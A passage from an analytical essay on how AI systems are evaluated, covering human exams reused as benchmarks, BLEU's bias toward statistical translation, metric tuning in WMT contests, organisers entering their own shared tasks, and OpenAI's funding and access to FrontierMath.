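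The most detailed evidence comes from personality tests. Some studies have concluded that models have human-like personalities because their average scores resemble people's. But these questionnaires mix statements with their opposites, so a model that always ticks the same box can score near the middle of the scale, where human averages also lie. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) starts from evidence that the dimensions on which people differ may not carry over to models. It reports that, across 50 models and 45 questionnaires written for people, a single dimension accounts for 47.1% of the variation between models.

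This evidence is less damaging to exams. A model that always chose option B would do badly on the SAT, so a high score must reflect some ability, though perhaps not the one the examiners meant to test. Sühr and colleagues also mention that a model's bar exam results drew publicity and that a Wyoming court sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases AI had invented. The lawyers' mistake is consistent with the concern about exams, but nothing in the account suggests that exam scores had misled them.

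Tests that researchers write for machines need the same validation. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model tuned for law may get a higher overall score without being more intelligent in general. They also admit that nobody has settled what population a test for AI should be calibrated on. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. Their argument is a reason not to take exam scores at face value, but it doesn't favor developers' tests until someone has validated those too.

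### How often benchmarks reuse exams

Branford and Kraft took their figure on contested definitions from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* reports that 38.2% of the benchmarks used human exams and other existing sources. Elsewhere, it describes the same 38.2% as reusing data from earlier benchmarks or exams, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. The share that used human exams is probably below 38.2%.

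Bean and colleagues recommend new questions over reused ones, and say that researchers who reuse an exam should analyse its strengths and limitations for the new purpose. For example, students sit the AIME mathematics contest without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, so the reviewers suggest adding reworded versions.

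The other recommendations apply to any benchmark. Benchmark designers should define the ability being tested, keep unrelated skills such as formatting from affecting the score, check for contamination, test whether differences are statistically significant, study the errors, and explain why the test measures what it is meant to. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and only 53.4% with evidence of validity. Researchers wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of them, so writing questions specially for machines evidently doesn't ensure that anyone checks what they measure.

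### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If exams measured people and machines in the same way, questions that were hard for one would tend to be hard for the other. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on 4,183 exam questions whose difficulty for people was known from trials with students.

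To estimate each question's difficulty for models, they used a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Li and colleagues then compared the order of the questions by difficulty for models with their order for people. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and a correlation of 0 would mean they were unrelated.

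| Exam | Correlation of difficulty | All questions: share that over 90% of models solved | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
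| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, the questions that medical students found hardest were almost as easy for the models as the rest. Difficulty for people better matched difficulty for models in SAT mathematics, where nearly all the models solved 32.2% of the hardest third, compared with 54.6% of all questions.

The low correlation on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. When almost every model solves three-quarters of the questions, it is hard to tell from the data which of those are harder. An earlier study, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), found closer agreement, perhaps partly because it used the weaker models of the time. The answers of its 50 simulated test-takers gave estimates of the questions' characteristics similar to those from 50 undergraduates.

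Säuberli and colleagues avoided some of the ceiling effect by measuring how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, not just whether the model chose it. They compared this with the share of students who answered correctly. For 18 openly available models, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 on the Cambridge reading questions for lower-intermediate learners. The correlations were generally weaker on American school tests of reading, history and economics. On some fourth-grade history questions, a few models were significantly more confident when students found the question harder.

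In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was for models. They compared this with signs of how hard the question is for people, such as its school grade or an expert's rating, and mostly found little or no correlation. These signs are only guesses at what people find hard, so the study is weaker evidence than studies that use real students' results.

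A low correlation limits how far anyone can generalise from a score, though it doesn't by itself mean that the score is wrong. If a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, their order of difficulty for the model barely affects its score. But while a student who solves the hardest questions in a medical exam can almost certainly handle easier ones, including those that weren't on the exam, the same inference is much less safe for a model.

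### The same total from different questions

Zeinfeld and colleagues did a check similar to the one Sühr and colleagues call for. They had six chatbots take the chemistry test and the mathematical part of a university entrance exam 20 times each. For each question, they tested whether a chatbot and a student with equal scores on the rest of the test had the same chance of answering correctly. Exam boards use this method, called differential item functioning, to find questions that are unfair to a group of students.

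Their more reliable version of the method flagged 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions, six of which favoured the chatbots. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times, and the method flagged nothing on that exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged 10 of the 22 questions, one of which was unreliable. The table groups the chemistry questions by result and gives average success rates, calculated from the figures for each question.

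| Chemistry questions | Students | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four that favoured chatbots | 46% | 89% |
| Five that favoured students | 83% | 44% |
| The other 13 | 75% | 85% |
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |

Students and chatbots had similar totals but earned them on different questions. Across the 22 questions, the two groups' success rates were almost uncorrelated (about −0.07). The chatbots did well at tracking a concentration through a series of dilutions and at avoiding wrong options based on students' common misconceptions. They did badly on diagrams that leave out the solvent molecules and on questions that depend on a small point of wording. The chatbots would have scored 43 points above the students on a test containing only the type of question that favoured chatbots, and 39 points below them on a test containing only the type that favoured students.

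On the actual test these differences largely cancelled out. The net effect of the nine reliably flagged questions was to reduce the chatbots' lead over the students from 10 points to 5. That drop of about 5 points is a rough estimate of the mismatch on one short test, and it leaves out any points the chatbots would have lost on questions too obvious to include. It also mixes older and newer chatbots, and the newer ones may have seen some of the questions in training.

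### Whether the basics are still missing

Davis expected AI programs to be "capable of superhuman calculations at one minute, and subhuman confusions at the next". They are now capable of such calculations, as their perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad show.

The confusions are harder to find in written exams. Li and colleagues found that most models failed no more than 1.3% of the third of questions that were easiest for people, and that GPT-5 answered between 92% and 98% of each exam correctly. But even the easiest third of a medical licensing exam is far above the level of Davis's peanuts example. Exam questions can't show whether a model lacks knowledge that examiners never test, so these results neither confirm nor refute his prediction about such gaps.

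Pictures still caused confusion in the chemistry test. On two questions about diagrams and symbols, which 92% and 97% of students answered correctly, the chatbots succeeded 48% and 67% of the time. Half of the chatbots were older versions, such as GPT-4o, and they might account for all of these failures, but they can't account for all the failures on two other questions. On a question about gas volumes, the chatbots succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 78% for students. Even if the older versions had failed every time, the newer ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) would have succeeded only about 73% of the time. By the same reasoning, the newer ones succeeded at most about half the time on the last question of the test, which 66% of students answered correctly.

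So some of the leading models of early 2026 still showed the combination Davis predicted, though in a milder form, since misreading a diagram of a solution is a more specialised failure than not knowing that a watermelon can't be folded. The set-up may also have contributed to the errors, because the researchers uploaded each test as a single PDF and asked only for a list of final answers. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better on the same questions.

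### Ranking similar models

The mismatch may matter little to someone choosing between two similar language models, because it would largely cancel out when their scores are compared. This assumes that the same questions are hard for both models, and Kordi and colleagues provide some support for that. They sorted questions by how difficult they were for thousands of existing models, then tested a family of models, Qwen3, that had played no part in the sorting. The Qwen3 models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. Questions that are hard for some language models evidently tend to be hard for others, even where people would rank their difficulty differently.

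Sühr and colleagues accept a version of the reply. They cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. The systems' accuracy changed considerably on the new images, but their ranking stayed much the same.

They add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rival companies' language models aren't. In some other experiments, systems that scored higher on the original test set tended to score no better on a new one, or even worse. The entrance exam and the chemistry test don't show how well the reply holds for today's chatbots, because Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled the results of all six chatbots and compared them with people's, not with one another.

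Exams can also become too easy to rank models usefully, even when they mismeasure every model equally. In the study by Li and colleagues, about 504 of the 667 medical licensing questions were each solved by over 90% of the models. The ranking of the better models therefore depends mostly on the other 163 or so, which the exam board chose because they distinguished stronger medical students from weaker ones.

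## How computational linguistics has handled the question

Davis's evidence that researchers can write their own tests comes from computational linguistics, the study of how computers process human language. Davis says researchers in the field have learned that good tests and metrics take a very substantial effort, which they can't avoid by using existing materials. According to Davis, none of them "would dream of" judging a language program by its score on the English-language SATs, and they have "not generally been much troubled" by the worry that researchers might write tests that favor their own systems.

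The last claim matters most, because it is his only evidence from practice that developers' tests do little harm. But a field could be untroubled either because the conflict of interest is harmless or because people other than the developers control the tests, as they did in the first years of organised testing in computational linguistics.

### Tests that the funder held

The field's evaluations grew out of distrust. In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Its report, known as the ALPAC report, devastated American research funding for a long time, according to Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*. In 1969 Pierce compared most of the people working on speech recognition to mad inventors and untrustworthy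 engineers.

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe what happened when researchers judged their own success. Kenneth Church was a graduate student during the AI boom of the late 1970s, when hardly anyone evaluated anything. Each funding proposal promised more than the last, and at the end of each round researchers declared the old problems solved and moved on to harder ones. In the late 1980s, Church was preparing a paper on part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb or other word class. People told him that tagging, and syntax as a whole, had already been solved. Neither had, and the audience was pleased to see a program that worked. Peer review helped little in those years, because reviewers favoured papers from their own school of thought.

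Charles Wayne, who ran language research programmes at DARPA, revived funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. From 1987, DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks. NIST prepared the test, withheld it until the evaluation and scored every entrant the same way. One of DARPA's aims was to protect itself against fraud.

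Shared tasks still follow much the same pattern, which Parra Escartín and colleagues describe in four phases. Entrants train their systems on data from the organisers, then run them on a blind test set. The organisers compare the outputs with answers they prepared beforehand. Finally, entrants can raise problems with the evaluation before they accept the results, so developers can point out errors in the organisers' answers without choosing the test questions.

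DARPA brought machine translation into the scheme in the early 1990s. White (1992) explained in *The DARPA Methodology* that the agency hoped it would join its other language programmes. The systems were hard to compare because, according to White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), they translated different languages, rested on different theories and served different users. The 1992 evaluation therefore relied on people. A comprehension test measured how accurate and clear the translations were, and a panel for each language judged how faithful they were to the source. In 1993 the evaluators looked at adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how well the translation reads).

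So developers were not in charge of these evaluations of their own systems. DARPA wanted to know whether its money was well spent, and NIST had no system in the contest. Researchers may have been untroubled by conflicts of interest because this arrangement had removed the most obvious one. If so, the early history supports Davis over people who would use school exams, since these tests were made for machines, but it also supports those who want outsiders to control the tests.

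Withholding the tests did not guarantee that they measured the right thing. Church and Hestness report that their colleague Jack Godfrey saw a large gap between systems' performance in academic contests and on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about, which they call Godfrey's Gap. They also worry that the field has replaced debates without content with "mindless metrics".

### Researchers take over

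Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in the field's papers in the early 1990s but usual ten years later. Researchers also increasingly organised the contests, known as shared tasks, themselves. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues counted 67 shared tasks at three of the field's large conferences in 2020. No common set of rules governed them. The field came to look more like the one Davis describes, in which the people who build the systems also write the tests.

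Building a machine translation benchmark takes considerable effort. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a contest almost every year since 2006. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain how the organisers built the 2025 test. For the speech portion, they collected about 2,700 videos in each source language. Sampling removed 90% of these, and a manual check removed about two-thirds of the rest, leaving roughly 90 clips per language. For the news portion, they used articles from February 2025 to limit the chance that a system had seen them in training. Human translators produced reference translations, and professional annotators judged the systems' output for about half of the language pairs.

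The organisers also wanted a harder test than in earlier years. They used a separate model to predict each passage's translation difficulty from the source text alone, rather than filtering against the leading systems.

The raw texts already existed, but no ready-made test was available. The report on the contest has 29 authors, six of whom worked for Cohere, Google or Microsoft. Cohere and Google both had models in the comparison. NIST had no such stake in the DARPA evaluations.

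### BLEU, a metric from one group of competitors

Davis mentions in brackets that he had heard people argue that the near-universal use of a metric called BLEU had distorted machine translation research. The complaint deserves more attention, because BLEU is probably the field's clearest case of developers supplying the metric that scores their own systems.

Having people judge translations is slow and expensive, and a researcher adjusting a system may want a new score every few hours. In 2002, researchers at IBM proposed an automatic substitute. IBM had pioneered statistical machine translation, in which a program learns which phrases tend to correspond from large collections of translated text, rather than relying on the older method of writing dictionaries and grammatical rules by hand.

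BLEU measures how much a system's output overlaps with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens (words or punctuation marks). For each length from one to four it calculates a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams in the output that match a reference) / (all n-grams in the output)

The score combines the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

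The weights w are normally all ¼, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the precisions. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. If c is the length of the output and r is the length of the closest reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, examine a sentence from a 2005 NIST evaluation. The sentence describes a man named Orejuela on his way to a plane bound for Miami. One system translated it as "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." Four human translations served as references.

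The output has 18 tokens, of which 15 match. The words "when" and "taken" appear in none of the references. The second comma doesn't count either, because no reference has more than one. Longer n-grams match less often:

| Length of n-gram | Matches | Total in the output | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |

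The geometric mean of the four precisions is about 0.42. The closest reference also has 18 tokens, so the brevity penalty is e⁰, or 1, and the score stays at 0.42. (In real use, BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so a single sentence is only an illustration.)

The score does not depend on whether the matching pieces come in a sensible order. Seven of the 17 pairs of neighbouring tokens have no match. Cutting the sentence at those seven points and shuffling the eight pieces loses no matches, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to order them. One ordering begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm" and gets the same 0.42. Replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score either.

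No serious system produces sentences like these, so the example shows only what BLEU can't detect. Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked for failures in practice. In the 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that people ranked first of seven came sixth on BLEU. Two values of R², the share of the variation in human scores that BLEU can account for, show how much this one entry mattered.

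| Human judgement | R² with the entry | R² without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

The entry was an odd one. English speakers who were not working from the Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six were all statistical systems that had learned from the same translated texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to get high BLEU scores. BLEU ranked these six well and misjudged the one that worked differently. (Callison-Burch had written the description of the human-aided entry for NIST, so BLEU's critics had an interest in the matter too.)

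A human-aided entry can't show whether BLEU is fair to different kinds of machine, and seven data points are a very small sample. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with Systran, a commercial rule-based system. They trained one statistical system on a collection of French and English records of the European Parliament, with 14 to 15 million words in each language, and another on 1/64 of that collection. They chose the的second system because its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 sentences. Compared with their ratings, BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

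The choice of text may be part of the reason. The test sentences came from the same parliamentary records as the training data, so the statistical systems had learned the style of those records. A metric that counts matching phrases rewards that style, whereas a human judge can accept a good translation in different words.

IBM's researchers built statistical translation systems, and the metric they proposed, BLEU, favoured such systems over those built in other ways. This is author bias by the definition used here. Nothing suggests that the researchers intended it, and they gained no special advantage over other statistical groups, which could also tune their systems to BLEU.

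How far BLEU distorted research is harder to establish. Callison-Burch and colleagues complain that papers routinely reported better BLEU scores without showing any translations. They list several lines of work that had failed to improve BLEU scores but might deserve a second look, such as using syntax or identifying which sense of a word a writer intends. That is a reasonable suspicion, but they don't show that any of these ideas would have produced better translations.

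"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) supports keeping BLEU for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems built in similar ways, but not for comparing systems built in very different ways. DARPA's evaluators had to compare very different systems in 1992, and they used human judges.

### Systems tuned to the metrics that score them

Even a metric that favours no method can mislead once developers train their systems to score well on it, as many do. In a survey that Parra Escartín and colleagues published in 2021, 66% of respondents said they tended to tune their systems to a contest's metric rather than to real applications, and 40% said they always did. Several defended this in their comments, saying that people enter contests to win.

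WMT's organisers have tried to limit the damage by using several metrics. For the preliminary ranking in 2024 they averaged two deliberately different ones, according to Slator's *It's LLMs vs. MT Again in WMT24 Preliminary Results*. One compared each translation with a human reference, and the other estimated its quality without one. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024) reports that professional annotators then evaluated the translations.

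In 2025 the organisers of the WMT general machine translation task ranked systems by combining five automatic scores for most languages. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that some developers had optimised their models for metrics used in the ranking, which can inflate the scores. Combining five metrics gives limited protection, because several are models trained to imitate human ratings and their scores tend to rise and fall together. The organisers had hoped that two further scores, from language models acting as judges, would be harder to exploit, but some entrants had already used the same judging method as a reward when training their systems.

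The human evaluation showed how misleading the automatic ranking could be. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic scores in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the entries that met the contest's limits on size and training data.

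The exception was Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, in which Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st. The organisers didn't trust the trained metrics for Bhojpuri, so they used a simpler one that counts matching characters and words. Shy-hunyuan-MT may just be weak in Bhojpuri, rather than dependent on the trained metrics for its lead elsewhere. The organisers scored Maasai in the same simple way, and since Bhojpuri was the only exception, Shy-hunyuan-MT presumably came first in Maasai.

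The automatic scores also had effects that the human evaluation couldn't undo. The organisers could have people judge only about 18 systems for each language pair, so they used the automatic ranking to choose which ones. For the rest, the automatic ranking was the official result. A developer who tuned a system to the metrics could therefore take a place in the human evaluation from a better system.

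The two language models that acted as judges in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, were also among the systems being compared, and Tom Kocmi, who led the evaluation, worked for Cohere. In the published scores, neither judge put its own translations first for English to Czech or English to Egyptian Arabic. For Czech, Command A gave its highest score to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 gave its highest score to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version of Command A adapted for the contest came fifth with Command A as judge and sixth with GPT-4.1. Results for two language pairs can't rule out a small bias by the judges towards their own translations, but they would probably have shown a large one.

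WMT is a better example for Davis than the DARPA evaluations are. Its organisers include developers, they acknowledged the weaknesses of their metrics in print, and they let professional annotators overrule the automatic scores. Their remedy for biased metrics was much the same as DARPA's in 1992. It is also expensive, and a single developer writing its own benchmark may have no reason to pay for it. The organisers evidently meant to continue with human evaluation, since *Pearmut* (2026) cites their forthcoming report on the 2026 contest, and the report's title refers to human evaluation "at scale".

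### Organisers who enter their own contests

The conflict of interest is most direct when the organisers of a shared task also enter it, because they have seen the test data, or could have. Parra Escartín and colleagues raised this concern in 2017, and also discussed annotators who compete on data they have labelled. Both groups could train their systems for longer than other entrants, look at the test set early, or even select test items that suit their systems.

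They accused nobody. They wrote that the overlap "has not yet revealed itself to be a major issue" and that the community generally trusted the people involved. They also saw a good reason to allow it, because when few people study a language, the organisers may be among the only researchers able to enter. They suggested that organisers announce any overlap.

Three years after Davis's position paper first appeared, researchers still broadly agreed with his description of the field. But trust reflects what people believe about their colleagues, and is weak evidence of whether organisers' systems gain points.

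The same group surveyed the field between April and June 2017 and analysed 167 of the 175 responses. About 60% leaned towards letting organisers submit their own systems and 40% against. Most people had no strong view, since 53% chose one of the two middle options. Some opponents would have let organisers supply a baseline but kept their systems out of the ranking, because organisers know too much about the data. Defenders replied that a ban could put people off organising contests. Many on both sides wanted more openness, and 12 of the 43 people who added a comment mentioned transparency.

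These respondents answered an open invitation on mailing lists and social media, so they may not represent the field, and the question's wording confused some of them. Still, a 60 to 40 split doesn't suggest that the community had settled the matter. Respondents worried more about money, with some 81% agreeing that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage.

### Do organisers do better?

Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, answered the 2017 paper with data. They went through about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and recorded who had entered and where they finished. To compare contests of different sizes, they gave each team a normalised rank:

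normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

The winner gets 0 and the team in last place gets 1.

| Type of team | Teams | Average normalised rank | Average number of teams in the contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No company members | 732 | 0.52 | 12.1 |
| Some company members | 85 | 0.22 | 8.6 |
| Only company members | 93 | 0.23 | 7.5 |
| Organisers | 56 | 0.08 | 3.5 |

Organisers did far better than other entrants. Nissim and colleagues suggest that this may be because organisers mostly enter small, specialised contests with few participants.

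The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. A team with no advantage, equally likely to finish anywhere among n teams, has an average rank of (n + 1)/2. Subtracting 1 and dividing by n − 1 gives an average score of ½, however many teams compete. With three teams, the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. To average 0.08 in contests of that size without ever coming last, organisers would have to win 84% of the time and come second in the rest, whereas a team with no advantage would win a third of the time.

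Chance is also a poor explanation. If the 56 entries were independent, chance would typically move their average no more than about 0.07 from 0.5.

If every contest in the table had a complete ranking without ties, the normalised ranks of all the teams together would average 0.5. Weighted by the number of teams, they average about 0.44. Ties might account for this, or some low-ranked teams may be missing. Some contests may also have had a single entrant, for which the formula gives 0/0 and someone might have recorded a zero. Such zeros could make organisers' average rank in small contests look better than it should. But even if half of the organisers' entries were of this kind, the other half would still average 0.16.

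Organisers probably did have a real advantage, though it need not have come from the test. The people who set up a contest on a narrow problem are often the leading experts on it, and their opponents may be a student and a couple of groups trying the problem for the first time. Such weak opposition could produce an average near 0.08 even if the organisers never looked at the test data. Companies averaged about 0.22, so a group can do much better than most without having organised the contest.

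Early access to the data would produce the same pattern. An organiser who has spent months deciding how annotators should label difficult cases will know what counts as a right answer, even without training on any test items. The averages can't separate this advantage from expertise. Comparing how the same groups rank in contests they organised and in similar contests they didn't would separate them better. If organisers' lead shrank when somebody else wrote the test, it probably came from access to the data or the choice of items, whereas an unchanged lead would probably reflect skill.

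Nissim and colleagues also seem to have understated how often organisers compete. They write that organisers took part in 5.8% of the shared tasks, but 5.8% is the share of teams, since 56 of the 966 teams in the table were organiser teams. (Their figure for companies, 20%, is also a share of teams, 178 of the other 910.) In a sample of about 100 tasks, 5.8% would be six tasks with more than nine organiser teams each, yet the contests organisers entered had only 3.5 teams on average. At that average, the 56 organiser teams must have been spread over at least 16 contests, or about 16% of the sample, unless several of those contests were tracks within one shared task.

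Nissim and colleagues consider the conflict of interest "not relevant". They think shared tasks exist to advance research, and that fairness between competitors should come second. They would let organisers enter, provided that both the overview of the contest and the description of their system disclose it. In their sample, this disclosure was sometimes missing, but 98% of the organisers' teams published a description of their system, compared with 90% of teams without company members.

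This position is sensible if a contest is meant to find out which methods work, because readers can study a good idea from an organiser's system even if the system is ranked too high. It is much less sensible if somebody will use the ranking to choose a product or award a grant. Respondents to the 2017 survey disagreed about how much success in a shared task matters for future funding, but many thought it could help.

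### Current rules, and the return of exams

Rules for organisers have since become more explicit. In 2020 one group of researchers published a statement with its work explaining how it had separated the roles of organiser and participant. The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA), which runs one of the main conferences on speech technology, goes further in its *Code of Conduct for Challenge, Special Session, Tutorial and Workshop Organisers*. Organisers of its challenges must disclose conflicts of interest in advance, leave decisions about conflicted submissions to somebody neutral, and publish the evaluation criteria beforehand. They may not release data selectively or hide test conditions in ways that favour some participants, or use privileged information for their own advantage.

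Each organiser may have at most two accepted papers in a given challenge. Anyone who breaks the code can lose the right to organise future events or attend the association's conference.

The code doesn't forbid organisers from entering their own challenges. It also does little about unintentional author bias, which breaks no rule about data or privileged information. But speech researchers were worried enough about organisers' conflicts of interest to write rules and attach penalties, which makes it harder to say that the field is untroubled.

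Davis's remark about the SAT has held up worst. Davis himself notes that researchers had already proposed building an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exams. Sachan and his colleagues later promoted standardized tests as benchmarks among computational linguists. MMLU, for years one of the most quoted tests of language models, draws heavily on practice questions for human exams. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's SAT scores, including its score for reading and writing in English.

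Computational linguists in 2014 had no use for the SAT, because a program that only translates, or only labels parts of speech, can't take it. General-purpose language models changed this. They can attempt almost any exam in written form, and their developers don't have to write the questions. Davis's "argument from laziness" turned out to be more persuasive than he expected, at least where suitable exams exist. Exam boards have little reason to test translation from English into Bhojpuri or Maasai, so WMT's organisers still have to produce those tests themselves.

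## Whether outside authors and procedural rules remove the conflict

When no suitable exam exists, someone has to write a new test. Giving the job to outsiders could keep developers from slanting it, but outsiders need money and access to the models, and developers can supply both. Some competitions in other parts of computer science instead let competitors write the test items and rely on rules to limit bias.

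### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced in November 2024. OpenAI paid for the problems, which more than 60 mathematicians wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can read the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch decided to withhold. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

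Epoch also needed permission to name its funder. It asked before the November announcement but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December, with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or could read them. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying. The contract didn't prevent Epoch from telling them that much, and Epoch accepts that it should have been more open with them.

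One of the contractors complained publicly in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, writing that most contributors seemed to expect the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. A co-founder of Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But Epoch's lead mathematician could not yet vouch for o3's score because the held-out set was still unfinished, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

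The risk here is that OpenAI could train on the problems or work on the skills they reward. This differs from author bias, because OpenAI did not write the problems.

Epoch later published figures that partly test whether this happened. FrontierMath has a main set of problems (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller, harder one (Tier 4). The table shows OpenAI's access and the results of one of its models, both from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

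| | What OpenAI can read | GPT-5.4 Pro where OpenAI has the solutions | GPT-5.4 Pro on the held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | All 290 problems, 237 solutions | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 of 48 problems, with solutions | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did better on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but worse in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them in the held-out set.

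This is some evidence against large-scale cheating, but the comparison could easily miss a smaller advantage. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. Running rivals' models on both sets would help settle that. If Claude and Gemini also did ten points worse on the held-out problems, difficulty would explain the gap; otherwise, access would be a more likely explanation.

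Hiring mathematicians didn't guarantee correct problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and it quotes the results. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on Tier 4. The new version has 41 private Tier 4 problems, so 98% would mean missing only one. If the test covered all 41 and OpenAI's access had not widened, OpenAI lacked the solutions to at least 13 of them. GPT-6 Astra must then have solved at least 12 of those, which access to the other solutions can't explain.

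### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It also built two benchmarks from unsolved problems, which have no known answers for a funder to read.

Epoch AI alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, which launched in July 2026. Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions, and anyone can buy access to these programs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A company with access can test as many attempts as it likes before anyone else sees them, so it still has an advantage over a rival that doesn't buy access, although the rival could buy it too.

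The second, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked his favourites among those he considered significant and difficult. AI systems must write their proofs in Lean so a computer can check them. In the first results, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models got one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

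Epoch then ran GPT-6 Astra again with bigger budgets and different set-ups. Over all the attempts, which cost more than $220,000, it solved five problems, or about 7%. Epoch reported these attempts separately and kept the official score at 3%. A developer reporting its own result could have led with the 7%.

Bloom's taste still shapes the test, and Epoch AI calls the selection highly subjective. Fifty of the 68 formal problem statements also come from a Google project, although the problems themselves are Erdős's. Neither fact obviously favours a particular company's model.

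Epoch has also become less dependent on any one developer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, as well as paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Having several clients reduces the pressure to please any one of them, but not the pressure to stay on good terms with the industry. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio.

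### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena gives developers less control over the questions than FrontierMath does. Members of the public type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

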